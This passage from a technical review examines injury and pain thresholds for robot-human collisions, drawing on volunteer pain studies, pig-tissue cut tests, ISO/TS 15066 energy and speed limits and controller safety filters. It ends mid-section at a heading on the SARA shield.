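Pain may also begin at a higher force in an impact because soft tissue is viscous and resists fast compression more strongly than slow compression. In the Fraunhofer tests with the small block, pain at the thigh began at 66 N when pressed and 122 N when struck, although the block had sunk in almost the same distance, 36 mm and 37 mm. The calf results were similar, with 57 N at 32 mm when pressed and 128 N at 34 mm when struck. At these fleshy sites, pain seems to depend on how far the tissue deforms, and a faster impact needs more force to deform it that far. On the back of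 the hand, where there is little flesh over the bone, volunteers tolerated about 50% more deformation when struck than when pressed, so viscosity cannot be the whole explanation.

### From individual thresholds to a limit

In a pressing test, a volunteer's threshold is the force at the moment the switch moves. In a pendulum test, it lies between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so both teams took the midpoint. If the first blow hurt, they used half its force. If even the hardest blow did not hurt, they used its full force.

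Sorting these thresholds from lowest to highest produces a curve that gives, for any force, the share of volunteers who would already feel pain. Both teams found that a log-logistic function fitted most of their data best:

$$P(F)=\frac{1}{1+\left(m/F\right)^{k}}$$

$P(F)$ is the share of people in pain at force $F$, $m$ is the median threshold and $k$ sets the steepness. For the cylinder on the upper arm, the Kyung Hee team's fitted quartiles are 188, 226 and 272 N, which correspond to $m$ = 226 N and $k$ of about 6. The curve then predicts that, among men like those in the study, fewer than 1% would feel pain at 100 N, about 8% at 150 N and 97% at 400 N.

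The Fraunhofer team's model also shifts the curve according to the share of men in the group. In the model, men's thresholds for padded blows to the upper arm are about 1.7 times women's. An engineer can enter a percentile and the share of men in a workforce to get a force limit. The team's proposed limits assume that 70% of the workers are men.

ISO/TS 15066 sets its limit at the 75th percentile of the thresholds, so three-quarters of the volunteers had reported pain at or below that force. In the upper-arm example, a designer who wanted to hurt no more than a quarter of people would have to lower the limit from 272 N to 188 N.

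Choosing one percentile also discards the information that a graded cost would need. With a limit of 272 N, reducing an impact from 270 N to 150 N does not lower a policy's cost, because both forces are permissible. On the curve, the same reduction lowers the share of people in pain from about 74% to 8%, so a cost based on the curve would favor gentler impacts even below the limit.

The pain curve is already near its maximum at 400 N, so a blow of 800 N would receive almost the same penalty as one of 400 N, although it could do far more damage. A cost function for hard collisions therefore also needs curves for outcomes worse than pain.

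In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) slowly pressed 29 sites on 40 men aged 20 to 29. For each press, they recorded the pressure at which pain began and the pressure at which it reached the most the man could bear. Volunteers were to stop when they could hardly endure the pain or felt that continuing might injure them. Pain began at 53 to 148 N/cm² at joints, muscles and nerves. The maximum bearable pressure was 250 to 410 N/cm² at a group of sites that included the forehead. Because these ranges cover different sites, they do not give a ratio between the two thresholds. Both thresholds are based on reports of pain, and neither marks the start of tissue damage.

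### Whether pain comes before injury

Pain depends on more than the load. Lucas and colleagues list emotional state and mental health among the influences, and they gave volunteers a questionnaire on their mood before and after each test. Expectation also matters. Volunteers in a pendulum study knew that each blow would be harder than the last and that they could stop at any time. Masks and headphones hid the moment of impact, but the volunteers still knew it was coming. Some may have stopped early out of apprehension, and others may have tolerated harder blows than they would if hit unexpectedly at work.

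Defenders of pain thresholds reply that pain comes before injury, so a limit based on pain is cautious even if volunteers report pain imprecisely. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which injury began at about three times the force that caused slight pain. Most studies assumed that pain comes first, but Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) point out in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* that nobody had verified this. They tested 22 volunteers to the point of injury at four sites on the arm and hand, and compared existing pain limits with the load at which a quarter of people would be injured. The pain limits gave suitable protection, "albeit not for all body locations".

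The Mainz study also contains some evidence against the reply. Ten of the 100 volunteers developed very small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, although every press stopped at the first sign of pain. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* counts even a minor bruise as the onset of injury. By that definition, pressing to the pain threshold injured one volunteer in ten. The risk per press was small, since 12,047 measurements produced 16 bruises. The bruises appeared only from the second round onwards, so repeated pressing may have contributed. The Kyung Hee team saw two cases of reddened skin but no bruises.

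Behrens and Elkmann noted that visual examination overlooks damage that an MRI scan can detect, so injury may begin at lower loads than the bruise data suggest. A pain limit still protects healthy adults well against serious harm from blunt contact, but it is less reliable at preventing bruises, particularly when a robot touches the same place repeatedly.

### People and body sites the tests left out

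The evidence is weakest for people the studies excluded. Fraunhofer IFF accepted only volunteers of working age who passed a medical examination. The Kyung Hee pendulum study excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma, among other conditions, and included no women because too few applied. None of these studies included children. DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily apply to sick people.

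Age matters particularly for robots in homes and care facilities. It made little difference to pain thresholds in the Mainz study, where the oldest volunteer was 66, but Lucas and colleagues cite several studies that found lower thresholds in older people. Frail people may also be injured at lower forces, and someone with reduced sensation might not feel pain before being injured. A cost function built on the existing curves would underestimate the harm to these people.

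The impact data are also thin for the most vulnerable parts of the body. The Fraunhofer head impacts involved only 20 people and covered the forehead, temple and chewing muscle. The 29 standard sites do not include the eyes, nose, teeth or throat. The tests that continued until a bruise or swelling appeared covered only the arm and hand. The maximum pendulum speed was 2 m/s, used only on the upper arm and thigh. The volunteer data are enough to predict that a humanoid's arm swinging into someone's face at 3 m/s would hurt, but not which injury it would cause.

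## Cuts, bruises and fractures in pig tissue

Researchers cannot cut volunteers to find out how hard a robot may hit someone with a sharp object. Car-crash data mostly cover the head, neck and chest, but robots are more likely to injure hands and fingers. A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) therefore struck pig feet in three linked studies. Robin Jeanne Kirschner is the first author of the studies, and Sami Haddadin, the first author of the DLR crash-test papers, co-authored all three.

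A pig's front foot resembles a human hand in its bones and soft tissue. The dew claws, two small toes at the back of the foot, stood in for fingers, and the middle of the foot stood in for the back of the hand. All three studies used the same three aluminium shapes, none with a sharpened blade. The wedge was a 90° prism that struck with a straight ridge. The "edge" was a tetrahedron that struck with a point like the corner of a metal box. The third was a sheet about 1.6 mm thick, similar to a circuit board.

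### Clamped fingers

In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg onto pig dew claws that could not recoil, at impact speeds of 0.2 to 2.0 m/s. After each of the 351 impacts, an examiner inspected the skin and opened the specimen to look for damage to muscle and bone. Most impacts left either an imprint or a cut. Bone injuries appeared when the sheet struck at more than 1.0 m/s with a mass of 2.6 kg.

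The force needed to cut the skin depended heavily on the shape. Cuts occurred at an average of 1,279 N with the wedge, 860 N with the sheet and 496 N with the edge. The standard deviations were more than half of these averages, so peak force alone would predict cuts poorly even for a known shape. The later pendulum studies did not settle how well peak force predicts cuts, because their sensors took only 300 readings per second and could miss the peak of a short impact.

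The team also tested its results on a real robot arm, which pushed a screwdriver and an electronics breadboard into dew claws held against a wooden wall. The arm's posture kept its effective mass below 2 kg. The screwdriver hit the bone 16 times at 0.1 m/s, with a kinetic energy of about 0.008 J, and the breadboard hit it 13 times at 0.2 m/s, with about 0.04 J. These gentle impacts left imprints but no open wounds. The test confirmed that the speeds used were safe for the specimens, but it did not show how much faster the robot could have moved safely.

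### Hands that can recoil

*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used two pendulums, one carrying the pig specimen and the other representing the robot. The specimen pendulum had an effective mass of 2.6 kg to represent a hand and forearm, or 6.4 kg to represent a whole arm. The robot pendulum had an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg and struck the specimen head-on at 0.25 to 2.0 m/s.

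The 714 valid impacts caused 333 skin cuts and 19 injuries to tendon or bone. Across all speeds, the edge cut the skin in 54% of impacts on the lighter arm and 63% on the heavier one. The sheet did so in about 40% of impacts on either arm, and the wedge in 20% and 32%, respectively. Cuts were much rarer at low speeds. Below 0.5 m/s, the wedge and sheet caused none, but the edge still cut the skin in 17% of impacts on the heavier arm.

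The wedge and sheet did less damage to the back of the foot than to the dew claws, probably because the contact area was larger. Kirschner and colleagues estimated that a robot able to tell a hand from a finger could in theory move up to eight times faster near the hand, if skin imprints are acceptable.

### Glancing blows

Real collisions are rarely head-on. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) adapted the pendulum rig so that the robot's tool struck at an angle and slid along the skin. They ran 1,080 experiments at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s, with robot masses of about 1.4 to 9.5 kg. The impact angles included 70° and a more glancing 45°, where 90° is head-on.

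| Injury | Cases at 45° | Cases at 70° |
|---|---|---|
| Skin imprint | 154 | 255 |
| Skin cut | 27 | 80 |
| Skin abrasion | 31 | 19 |
| Tendon injury | 1 | 6 |

Excluding imprints, the probability of injury was 11% at 45° and 19% at 70°, a statistically significant difference. Abrasions were more common at 45°, which makes sense because a tool that slides further scrapes more skin. Head-on impacts were more dangerous than those at either angle. In the previous study, almost half of them caused cuts, even though some were much slower.

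### Severity classes and energy thresholds

To compare injuries, the 2026 study used classes based on the machinery safety standard ISO 12100, with an added class for no injury. Unlike the injury scale from car crash testing, they depend mainly on the treatment needed and whether the person can recover:

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No visible injury | Pain or skin deformation that subsides |
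| S1 | Minor, reversible, needs first aid | Cut or abrasion |
| S2 | Reversible, needs professional medical care | Fracture, tendon or muscle injury |
| S3 | Irreversible | Amputation, severe nerve or blood vessel damage |
| S4 | Fatal | Injury causing imminent death |

The pig tests produced no injuries above S2. They also did not grade cuts by depth, so a paper cut and a deep gash would both count as S1.

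Kirschner and colleagues then went back to the data from all three studies. For each impact they calculated the robot's kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}m_R v^2$, where $m_R$ is its effective mass and $v$ its speed. They listed the energies at which each type of injury had occurred and took the 5th percentile as the threshold. If 100 impacts had caused cuts, for example, the threshold would be roughly the fifth-lowest energy among them. These are the resulting thresholds for open skin injuries to the hand and fingers, in joules:

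| Contact | Wedge | Sheet | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped, head-on | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.058 |
| Free to recoil, head-on | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.153 |
| Free to recoil, 70° | 2.68 | 1.10 | 0.78 |

For a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg, the wedge thresholds correspond to speeds of about 0.16 m/s for a clamped finger, 0.67 m/s for a free hand struck head-on and 1.16 m/s for a glancing blow. The paper's statement that glancing contact more than doubles the permissible energy holds for the wedge and the edge but not for the sheet, whose threshold rises only 1.6 times.

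A threshold of this kind is the 5th percentile of the energies of the blows that caused an injury, not the energy at which 5% of blows cause one. It therefore depends partly on which energies the researchers chose to test. Adding many harder impacts would have produced more injuries at high energies and raised the threshold, even though the skin was no tougher. The gentlest blow with the edge carried about 0.7 J, almost as much as the edge's glancing threshold of 0.78 J, and a few cuts occurred even at the lowest settings. The true threshold could therefore be much lower, and the team calls for gentler tests.

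Different interpretations of the same experiments can also give different limits. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) took limits from the first two pig studies for a safety filter, a layer that alters a robot's commands when they would exceed a limit. For the edge, it used 0.02 J for a clamped hand and 0.375 J for a free one. The 2026 figures are almost three times as high for the clamped hand and less than half as high for the free one.

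A graded cost would benefit more from curves showing how the probability of each injury rises with energy, like those the volunteer studies provide for pain. Someone could fit such curves to the pig data, which include harmless impacts as well as harmful ones. The curves would probably be shallow if they combined all the shapes, because harmless and harmful impacts overlapped in energy. At 70°, half of the harmless impacts carried more than 4.71 J, while a quarter of the S1 injuries occurred below 3.89 J. The only tendon injury at 45° occurred at 2.87 J.

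### How much of the energy reaches the tissue

The thresholds count all the robot's kinetic energy, although a free hand absorbs only part of it. The team chose this quantity because it is the most that the robot could transfer and because a controller can limit it directly. In the two-mass model that Zanella and colleagues derive, the robot and the body part move at the same speed when the tissue is most compressed. The energy of this shared motion does not deform the tissue. The share that does is

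$$\frac{\text{transferred energy}}{\text{robot's kinetic energy}}=\frac{m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

where $m_H$ is the effective mass of the body part. For the head-on pendulum tests, this share ranges from 22% (heaviest robot, lighter arm) to 67% (lightest robot, heavier arm). A clamped finger has to absorb everything.

This explains some of the gap between free and clamped contact. At the wedge's threshold in free contact, the tissue would have absorbed about 0.2 to 0.6 J, which is still at least four times the wedge's clamped threshold. The same calculation for the edge gives 0.03 to 0.10 J, which includes the edge's clamped threshold of 0.058 J. A sharp point may therefore cut the skin at about the same transferred energy whether or not the hand can move away.

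Comparing the transferred energy from a simulator with thresholds for total kinetic energy would make blows to a free hand look safer than they are. The thresholds for free impacts apply only to arms about as heavy as those in the tests, because a heavier body part recoils less and absorbs more of the energy.

### Earlier work on stabs, cuts and skin stress

The Munich studies continue research that Haddadin and others began at DLR. TUM's *Injury Biomechanics and Safety* traces the injury database to soft-tissue papers from 2010 to 2012. The 2010 work included stab and cut tests on pig tissue, and the wedge and edge shapes came from the 2012 work.

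*Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, by Park, Haddadin and colleagues, models a robot with a rounded surface striking a head with a 3 mm scalp and calculates how stress spreads through the skin. The model predicts a tear when the skin's tensile stress exceeds 1 MPa, and a bruise when the energy density exceeds the injury threshold that Povše and colleagues cited. For a 10 kg robot at 2 m/s with a surface radius of 15 mm, bruising began before tearing. About 15 mm of suitable foam prevented both.

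Such a model could estimate the harm from many surfaces without testing new pig feet for each one. But Park and colleagues note that their stress formula holds only when the surface's radius is larger than the contact area, so it does not apply to sharp contact. Their comparison with cadaver experiments covered forces and contact times, but not whether the skin tore. The pig tests therefore remain the better evidence for corners and thin sheets.

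### Pig feet and living hands

Pig skin is 1 to 6 mm thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick. Slaughterhouses also treat pig skin with heat, which makes it tougher. In *Thermally damaged porcine skin is not a surrogate mechanical model*, Gallagher, Kruger and colleagues (2022) reject heat-damaged pig skin as a stand-in for human skin, although the damage in their tests may differ from that in a slaughterhouse.

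Kirschner's team also drop-tested chicken drumsticks because of this toughening. The wedge cut chicken skin at an average of 93 N, about a fourteenth of the force for pig skin. Chicken skin, at 0.6 to 1.5 mm thick, is thinner than human skin, so this figure is probably too low for people, but the difference shows how much the choice of animal can affect the result.

The researchers also froze the pig feet and thawed them for about 10 to 12 hours before testing. *A micromechanical comparison of human and porcine skin before and after preservation* reports that one cycle of freezing and thawing changed the mechanical properties of both human and pig skin. Fresh human and pig skin differed when researchers pressed a small probe into them, but were more alike when a microneedle pierced them, which is somewhat encouraging for studies that test pointed tools on pig skin.

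The evidence for bone is mixed. The sheet injured pig bone at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 N, and most human cadaver fingers in an earlier car-window study broke at 1,011 to 2,129 N. But the weakest human fingers are much more fragile. *Dynamic pinch tolerance of the phalanges and interphalangeal joints* (2008) reports tests that squeezed the fingers of eight cadavers between narrow aluminium surfaces, in which the end bone of the little finger withstood only 245 N.

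Dead tissue also cannot bruise, so an imprint that counted as S0 on a pig's foot might have become a bruise on a living hand. Behrens and colleagues, by contrast, could observe bruising directly in their volunteers. The pig thresholds are therefore of little use for assessing blunt injuries. Kirschner's team expects human thresholds to be no higher than those for pigs, so it would be safest to treat the pig thresholds as upper bounds on the human ones until someone tests human tissue.

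### The shape of the held object

Even with these uncertainties, a cost based on energy alone would misjudge many collisions. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot whose kinetic energy peaks at 0.295 J in the zone where it slows down for people. The paper classifies the motion as safe because this is below a limit of 0.49 J for blunt contact with a hand. If the robot held something with a sharp corner, the same energy would be almost twice the 2026 threshold for a free hand and five times the threshold for a clamped finger. The blow to the free hand would still be within Thumm's limit of 0.375 J, however.

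If the cost were the energy divided by the threshold for each shape, a policy could learn to turn the metal wedge towards people. For a free hand struck head-on at 0.295 J, this cost is 1.9 for the edge, 0.6 for a blunt surface and 0.3 for the wedge. The wedge has a lower cost than the blunt surface because the blunt limit is based on pain and the wedge threshold on broken skin. Separate costs for pain and open wounds would avoid this problem, provided that the pain cost also takes the shape into account. The simulator would then need to model which part of the held object touches the person, at what angle, and whether the hand can move away.

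## Transferred-energy limits in the ISO standards

ISO/TS 15066 limits the transferred energy, which is the part of the robot's kinetic energy that the tissue stores at greatest compression, whereas the pig-foot thresholds count all of the kinetic energy. Its method is to calculate how much energy the tissue of each body region stores at the maximum permitted force, then convert that energy into a maximum speed for the robot. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 contains the same method. The method applies to "power and force limiting", a mode of operation in which a moving robot may touch a person.

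### From a force limit to a speed limit

The method uses the same two-mass model as the closed formula for the HIC, with effective masses $m_R$ and $m_H$, closing speed $v$ and a spring of stiffness $k$ for the tissue. In the calculation, the body part starts at rest.

On contact, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away. Compression is greatest when both masses move at the same speed, $v_*$. The total momentum stays the same throughout, which gives this shared speed:

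$$m_R\,v=(m_R+m_H)\,v_*\quad\Rightarrow\quad v_*=\frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

The kinetic energy before contact is $\tfrac12 m_R v^2$, and at greatest compression it is $\tfrac12(m_R+m_H)v_*^2$. The spring holds the difference, which is the transferred energy:

$$E=\frac12 m_R v^2-\frac12\,\frac{m_R^2}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2=\frac12\,\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

The reduced mass $\mu$ is always smaller than either mass, so even a very heavy robot transfers only limited energy to a light hand that is free to move.

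A spring compressed by a distance $x$ pushes back with a force $F=kx$ and stores an energy of $\tfrac12kx^2$, or $F^2/(2k)$. If the body region may bear a force of at most $F_{\max}$, the transferred energy must not exceed $F_{\max}^2/(2k)$. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

$$\frac12\,\mu v_{\max}^2=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}}$$

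If $E_{\max}$ is the energy limit, the same speed is $\sqrt{2E_{\max}/\mu}$. The preprint by Zanella and colleagues misprints this formula, omitting the 2 and putting $E_{\max}$ outside the square root.

Researchers disagree about whether the method is too strict. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, object that it assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not spring apart. Zanella and colleagues correctly point out that any rebound comes after greatest compression, when the force has already peaked, so the derivation above needs no assumption about it. Treating tissue as a spring is a more serious simplification, because real tissue resists fast compression more strongly than slow compression.

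### Limits for the face, forearm and hand

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for twelve body regions. Three of them appear below, with the energy limit calculated from the force limit and the stiffness:

| Body region | Force limit for pressing | Stiffness | Effective mass | Energy at the force limit |
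|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.028 J |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 0.32 J |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.13 J |

The forearm's energy limit is more than twice the hand's, although its force limit is only slightly higher. The forearm's softer tissue compresses further before the force reaches the limit, so it absorbs more energy.

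According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), these force limits come from a survey of 180 literature sources and mark the onset of injuries too slight to reach level 1 on the AIS. Many papers describe them as pain thresholds, but only the pressure limits come from the Mainz pain study. The energy and speed limits depend on the force limits, so they have a weaker basis than the pressure limits. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) has since used its volunteer data to calculate new force and pressure limits for all 29 body points.

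For transient contact, the specification doubles the force limits for every region except the face and skull. According to DGUV, the literature supports a factor of at least two. Doubling the force limit doubles the permissible speed and quadruples the permissible energy, so the energy limit for the hand rises from 0.13 to 0.52 J.

The Franka Emika Panda, a light arm common in research, has an effective mass of 5.545 kg by the ISO method if it carries nothing. With a free hand of 0.6 kg, the reduced mass is 0.541 kg. The stiffness is 75,000 N/m and the transient force limit is 280 N, so the speed limit is

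$$v_{\max}=\frac{280}{\sqrt{75{,}000\times0.541}}\approx1.39\ \text{m/s}$$

The same calculation gives 1.32 m/s for the forearm and only 0.15 m/s for the face.

At 1.39 m/s the arm carries about 5.4 J of kinetic energy, but only 0.52 J of it compresses the hand. Benzi and colleagues apply the tissue limit to all of the robot's kinetic energy. Zanella and colleagues criticise this because it treats every body part as clamped. For a free hand, it makes the energy limit about ten times stricter than the ISO method does.

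### Two ways to estimate the robot's mass

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass from the total mass $M$ of its moving parts and the payload $m_L$, which includes the gripper and anything it holds:

$$m_R=\frac{M}{2}+m_L$$

The formula needs only two numbers, but they can be hard to find. In a paper on conflicting readings of ISO/TS 15066, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) examined four commercial arms and found reliable manufacturer's data on the moving masses for only one.

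The formula also gives the same mass for every posture and direction. A more precise method uses the robot's inertia matrix $M(q)$, which describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration when they are at angles $q$. It also uses the Jacobian $J(q)$, a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. For an impact along a direction $u$, the effective mass is

$$m_u(q)=\frac{1}{u^{\mathsf T}J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^{\mathsf T}u}$$

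A force of 1 N on the contact point along $u$ produces joint torques of $J^{\mathsf T}u$. Multiplying these by $M^{-1}$ gives the joint accelerations, and multiplying again by $J$ gives the acceleration of the contact point. The denominator is the component of that acceleration along $u$. Mass is force divided by acceleration, so the effective mass is 1 divided by this component. For the Franka arm in the posture that Kirschner and colleagues tested, that mass was 2.9 kg, about half the ISO estimate.

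Zanella and colleagues calculated how much the speed limit depends on the method used to calculate the robot's mass. They placed the Franka's flange, the mounting plate at the end of the arm, at points 5 cm apart throughout its workspace, always pointing down, and considered 20 directions of impact at each point. With the direction-dependent mass, the speed limit for transient contact averaged 0.217 m/s for the face and 2.209 m/s for the hand. With the ISO mass, the limit was 90% of the direction-dependent average for the hand and 57% for the chest. The robot's mass matters much more for the chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kg, than for the hand, which is so light that it largely determines the reduced mass by itself.

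The figure for the hand seems too high. The reported speeds imply a transient force limit of about 400 N instead of the specification's 280 N. With 280 N, the average speed would be about 1.55 m/s, still seven times the limit for the face. The figure for the face agrees with the ISO limit of 65 N.

The ISO mass is usually conservative, but in some postures the arm's effective mass is higher than the formula assumes, and the calculated speed limit is then too high. An average speed limit is also too high for the postures in which the effective mass is greatest. In a simulator, the inertia matrix and the direction of impact are known, so a training cost could use the effective mass in that direction at each contact.

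### Clamped hands and arms

For a clamped body part, $m_H$ is effectively infinite, so the reduced mass equals $m_R$ and the speed limit becomes $F_{\max}/\sqrt{k\,m_R}$. Zanella and colleagues combined this formula with the lower force limits for pressing. The average speed limit for the hand dropped to 26% of its value for free contact, or 14% with the ISO mass. For the face, it dropped to 85%, or 47% with the ISO mass. The face's speed limit drops less because its force limit is not doubled for free contact and because the heavier head recoils less than a hand.

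The specification does not make this adjustment. For quasi-static contact it lowers the force limit, but it keeps the effective mass of a body part that can move away. Zanella and colleagues conclude that it may underestimate the risk to clamped body parts. The size of the gap follows from the ISO values. These are the speed limits for a Franka arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kg:

| Body region | Free, transient force limit | Pressing force limit, ISO body mass | Pressing force limit, body part clamped |
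|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.15 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Forearm and wrist | 1.32 m/s | 0.66 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 1.39 m/s | 0.69 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

The ISO formula for pressing allows the arm to approach a hand at 0.69 m/s. If a table top holds the hand in place, the model predicts a peak force of about 450 N, more than three times the limit of 140 N. For the chest, the permissible speed is only about 6% lower when clamping is assumed. The formula is therefore least protective for light body parts, and DGUV notes that clamped hands and forearms usually determine how an installer has to set up a robot.

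A simpler rule in the 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2 treats any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues raise a related objection to this rule, arguing that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed. Based on the figures in the table, the fairly light Franka arm would also exceed the limits for a face or a clamped hand.

Kirschner and colleagues found that the specification does not define the two types of contact consistently. In one place it defines transient contact as contact in which the body part can recoil, and in another it also requires the contact to be short. Many modern robots retract as soon as they detect a collision, so they may strike a clamped hand only briefly, and such a blow does not fully meet the definition of either type. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the 280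 N limit during the first half second and the 140 N limit after that. On this reading, the robot could first strike a clamped hand at 0.43 m/s, about twice the speed in the table.

Kirschner and colleagues tested such contacts by driving four robot arms into a fixed force sensor with springs that imitate human tissue. They did not test the Franka at 1.29 m/s, the speed they had calculated for a free hand, because they expected the force to exceed the sensor's 500 N maximum. They tested the arms at the much lower speeds calculated for a clamped hand, which should have produced about 280 N. The measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N, depending on the robot and where in its workspace the collision happened. For the back, they measured forces more than 100 N below the predictions.

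A better, direction-dependent estimate of the robot's mass did not solve the problem. It allowed the Franka to move at 0.55 instead of 0.40 m/s, but the force on the simulated hand then reached 413 N. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that an accurate model would also need to include how quickly each robot senses a collision and brakes. The energy formula can still rank impacts by severity, but anyone using it as a limit for clamped contact should first check it against measurements.

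### Why published limits for the face differ fourfold

The energy limit of 0.028 J for the face follows from the ISO force limit of 65 N and the stiffness of 75 N/mm. Thumm and colleagues instead use 0.11 J, which they take from the 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2. That figure corresponds to 130 N, exactly twice the force limit:

$$\frac{65^2}{2\times75{,}000}\approx0.028\ \text{J},\qquad\frac{130^2}{2\times75{,}000}\approx0.11\ \text{J}$$

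The difference therefore comes from doubling the face's force limit for transient contact, which DGUV's table does not allow. The draft's limits for the forearm (1.3 J) and chest (1.6 J) also match doubled force limits, so the draft may double the force limit for every region.

The volunteer tests support the lower limit. In Fraunhofer's tests, padded blows to the chewing muscle began to hurt at an average of 55 N, less than half of 130 N, so a designer who wants to avoid causing pain in the face has little reason to choose the higher limit.

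The choice of limit affects how fast a real robot could move. The 0.295 J peak of the factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* is 2.7 times the higher limit for the face and more than ten times the lower one. According to the paper, the robot could meet the 0.11 J limit by slowing to 43% of its normal speed instead of 70%. Meeting the 0.028 J limit would require slowing to about 22%. These comparisons are strict for a head that is free to recoil, because they count all the robot's kinetic energy.

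The paper considers a blow to the face unlikely because the robot works below 1.2 m. However, DGUV lists leaning over the work area among the situations a designer should expect. DGUV recommends arranging the workplace so that the robot cannot reach anyone's head, and never allowing contact with the eyes or larynx. Without such a layout, the speed limit for a robot that cannot detect which body part is nearby would have to allow for a blow to the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that this would limit the Franka to 0.15 m/s everywhere, or 0.10 m/s if clamping were possible.

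### Energy compared with force and pressure

The ISO energy limits provide no information about injury beyond the force limits, but they are useful because a controller can estimate the transferred energy before a collision from the closing speed and the two effective masses. Predicting the peak force also requires the contact stiffness, which depends on where the robot hits and on any padding.

The stiffness still matters, because it determines how much energy is permissible. The draft standard's limit for the hand is 0.49 J, which produces a force of about 270 N at the ISO stiffness. If the robot hit a knuckle twice as stiff, the same energy would produce about 380 N. With an energy limit, a designer still has to account for uncertainty about the contact, but only once, when choosing the limit.

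Researchers have also directly measured how much energy it takes to damage tissue. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the energy needed to fracture a skull varied less with loading speed than peak force did. Such thresholds also vary less between people than pain thresholds do, because an examiner can see a fracture but has to rely on volunteers to report pain. But most of these data come from cadavers, dummies and accident reconstructions, so they provide little information about bruises and other mild injuries.

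The main weakness of energy as a measure of harm is that it does not account for how the robot delivers it. Zanella and colleagues point out that a needle causes sharp pain at an energy at which a foam ball may cause none. For a clamped hand, Thumm and colleagues allow about 25 times as much energy from a blunt surface as from an edge. An energy limit therefore has to come with a description of the surface it applies to.

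Pressure accounts for sharpness directly, but according to DGUV, a large or padded surface may produce very little pressure and still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. An application therefore has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit.

This requirement also contradicts a suggestion by Zanella and colleagues that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² would let a robot move twice as fast. They treat the force limit as pressure times area, which holds only for small contacts. Under the ISO limits for the face, the permissible force stops rising at a contact area of about 0.6 cm². Beyond that, a larger surface does not justify a higher speed unless it also softens the contact.

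The formula $\tfrac12\mu v^2$ also leaves out the work that the motors do after contact. Its derivation assumes that no outside force acts on the two masses, which is reasonable for a blow that lasts a few milliseconds. But a robot that slowly pins a hand against a table has almost no kinetic energy when it touches the skin, and its motors can keep adding energy until they reach their torque limit. The formula would give a value close to zero however hard the robot squeezed, much as the HIC does for slow clamping. A cost that used only the energy at first contact would not penalize a policy for continuing to push, so the cost would also need a term for the contact force afterwards.

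## Injury limits enforced by the robot's controller

The main alternative to a training cost is to leave the policy unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter calculates how hard the robot could hit someone if it carried out the next command. If the result exceeds an injury limit, the filter slows the robot down. The policy can be a neural network or an ordinary program, because the filter only uses the motion the policy requests.

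### Speed limits from injury curves

*On Making Robots Understand Safety* (Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues, 2012) introduced an early filter of this kind. The team described impact injuries in medical terms and related them to the robot's mass, speed and contact shape. They stored the results as curves. Each curve is for a particular contact shape and gives the highest safe speed for any effective mass. In every control cycle, the controller calculates the direction in which the robot would hit the person and the robot's effective mass in that direction. It then reads the safe speed off the curve and slows the robot if it is moving faster.

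The thresholds from the Munich pig-foot tests show roughly what such curves look like. For the wedge striking a free hand head-on, the threshold of 0.908 J allows 0.95 m/s at an effective mass of 2 kg, 0.67 m/s at 4 kg and 0.48 m/s at 8 kg. For the edge, the speeds at the same masses are 0.39, 0.28 and 0.20 m/s. A robot could therefore move faster by choosing a posture with a lower effective mass or by turning a sharp corner away from the person.

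Thumm and colleagues point out that the method assumes a stationary person and a known contact point and direction. If the blow comes from an unexpected direction, the effective mass may be higher than the controller calculated, which would make the speed limit too high. Another group proposed averaging the effective mass over all directions, but this cannot guarantee safety because the effective mass in the actual direction may be higher than the average.

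### How the SARA shield works

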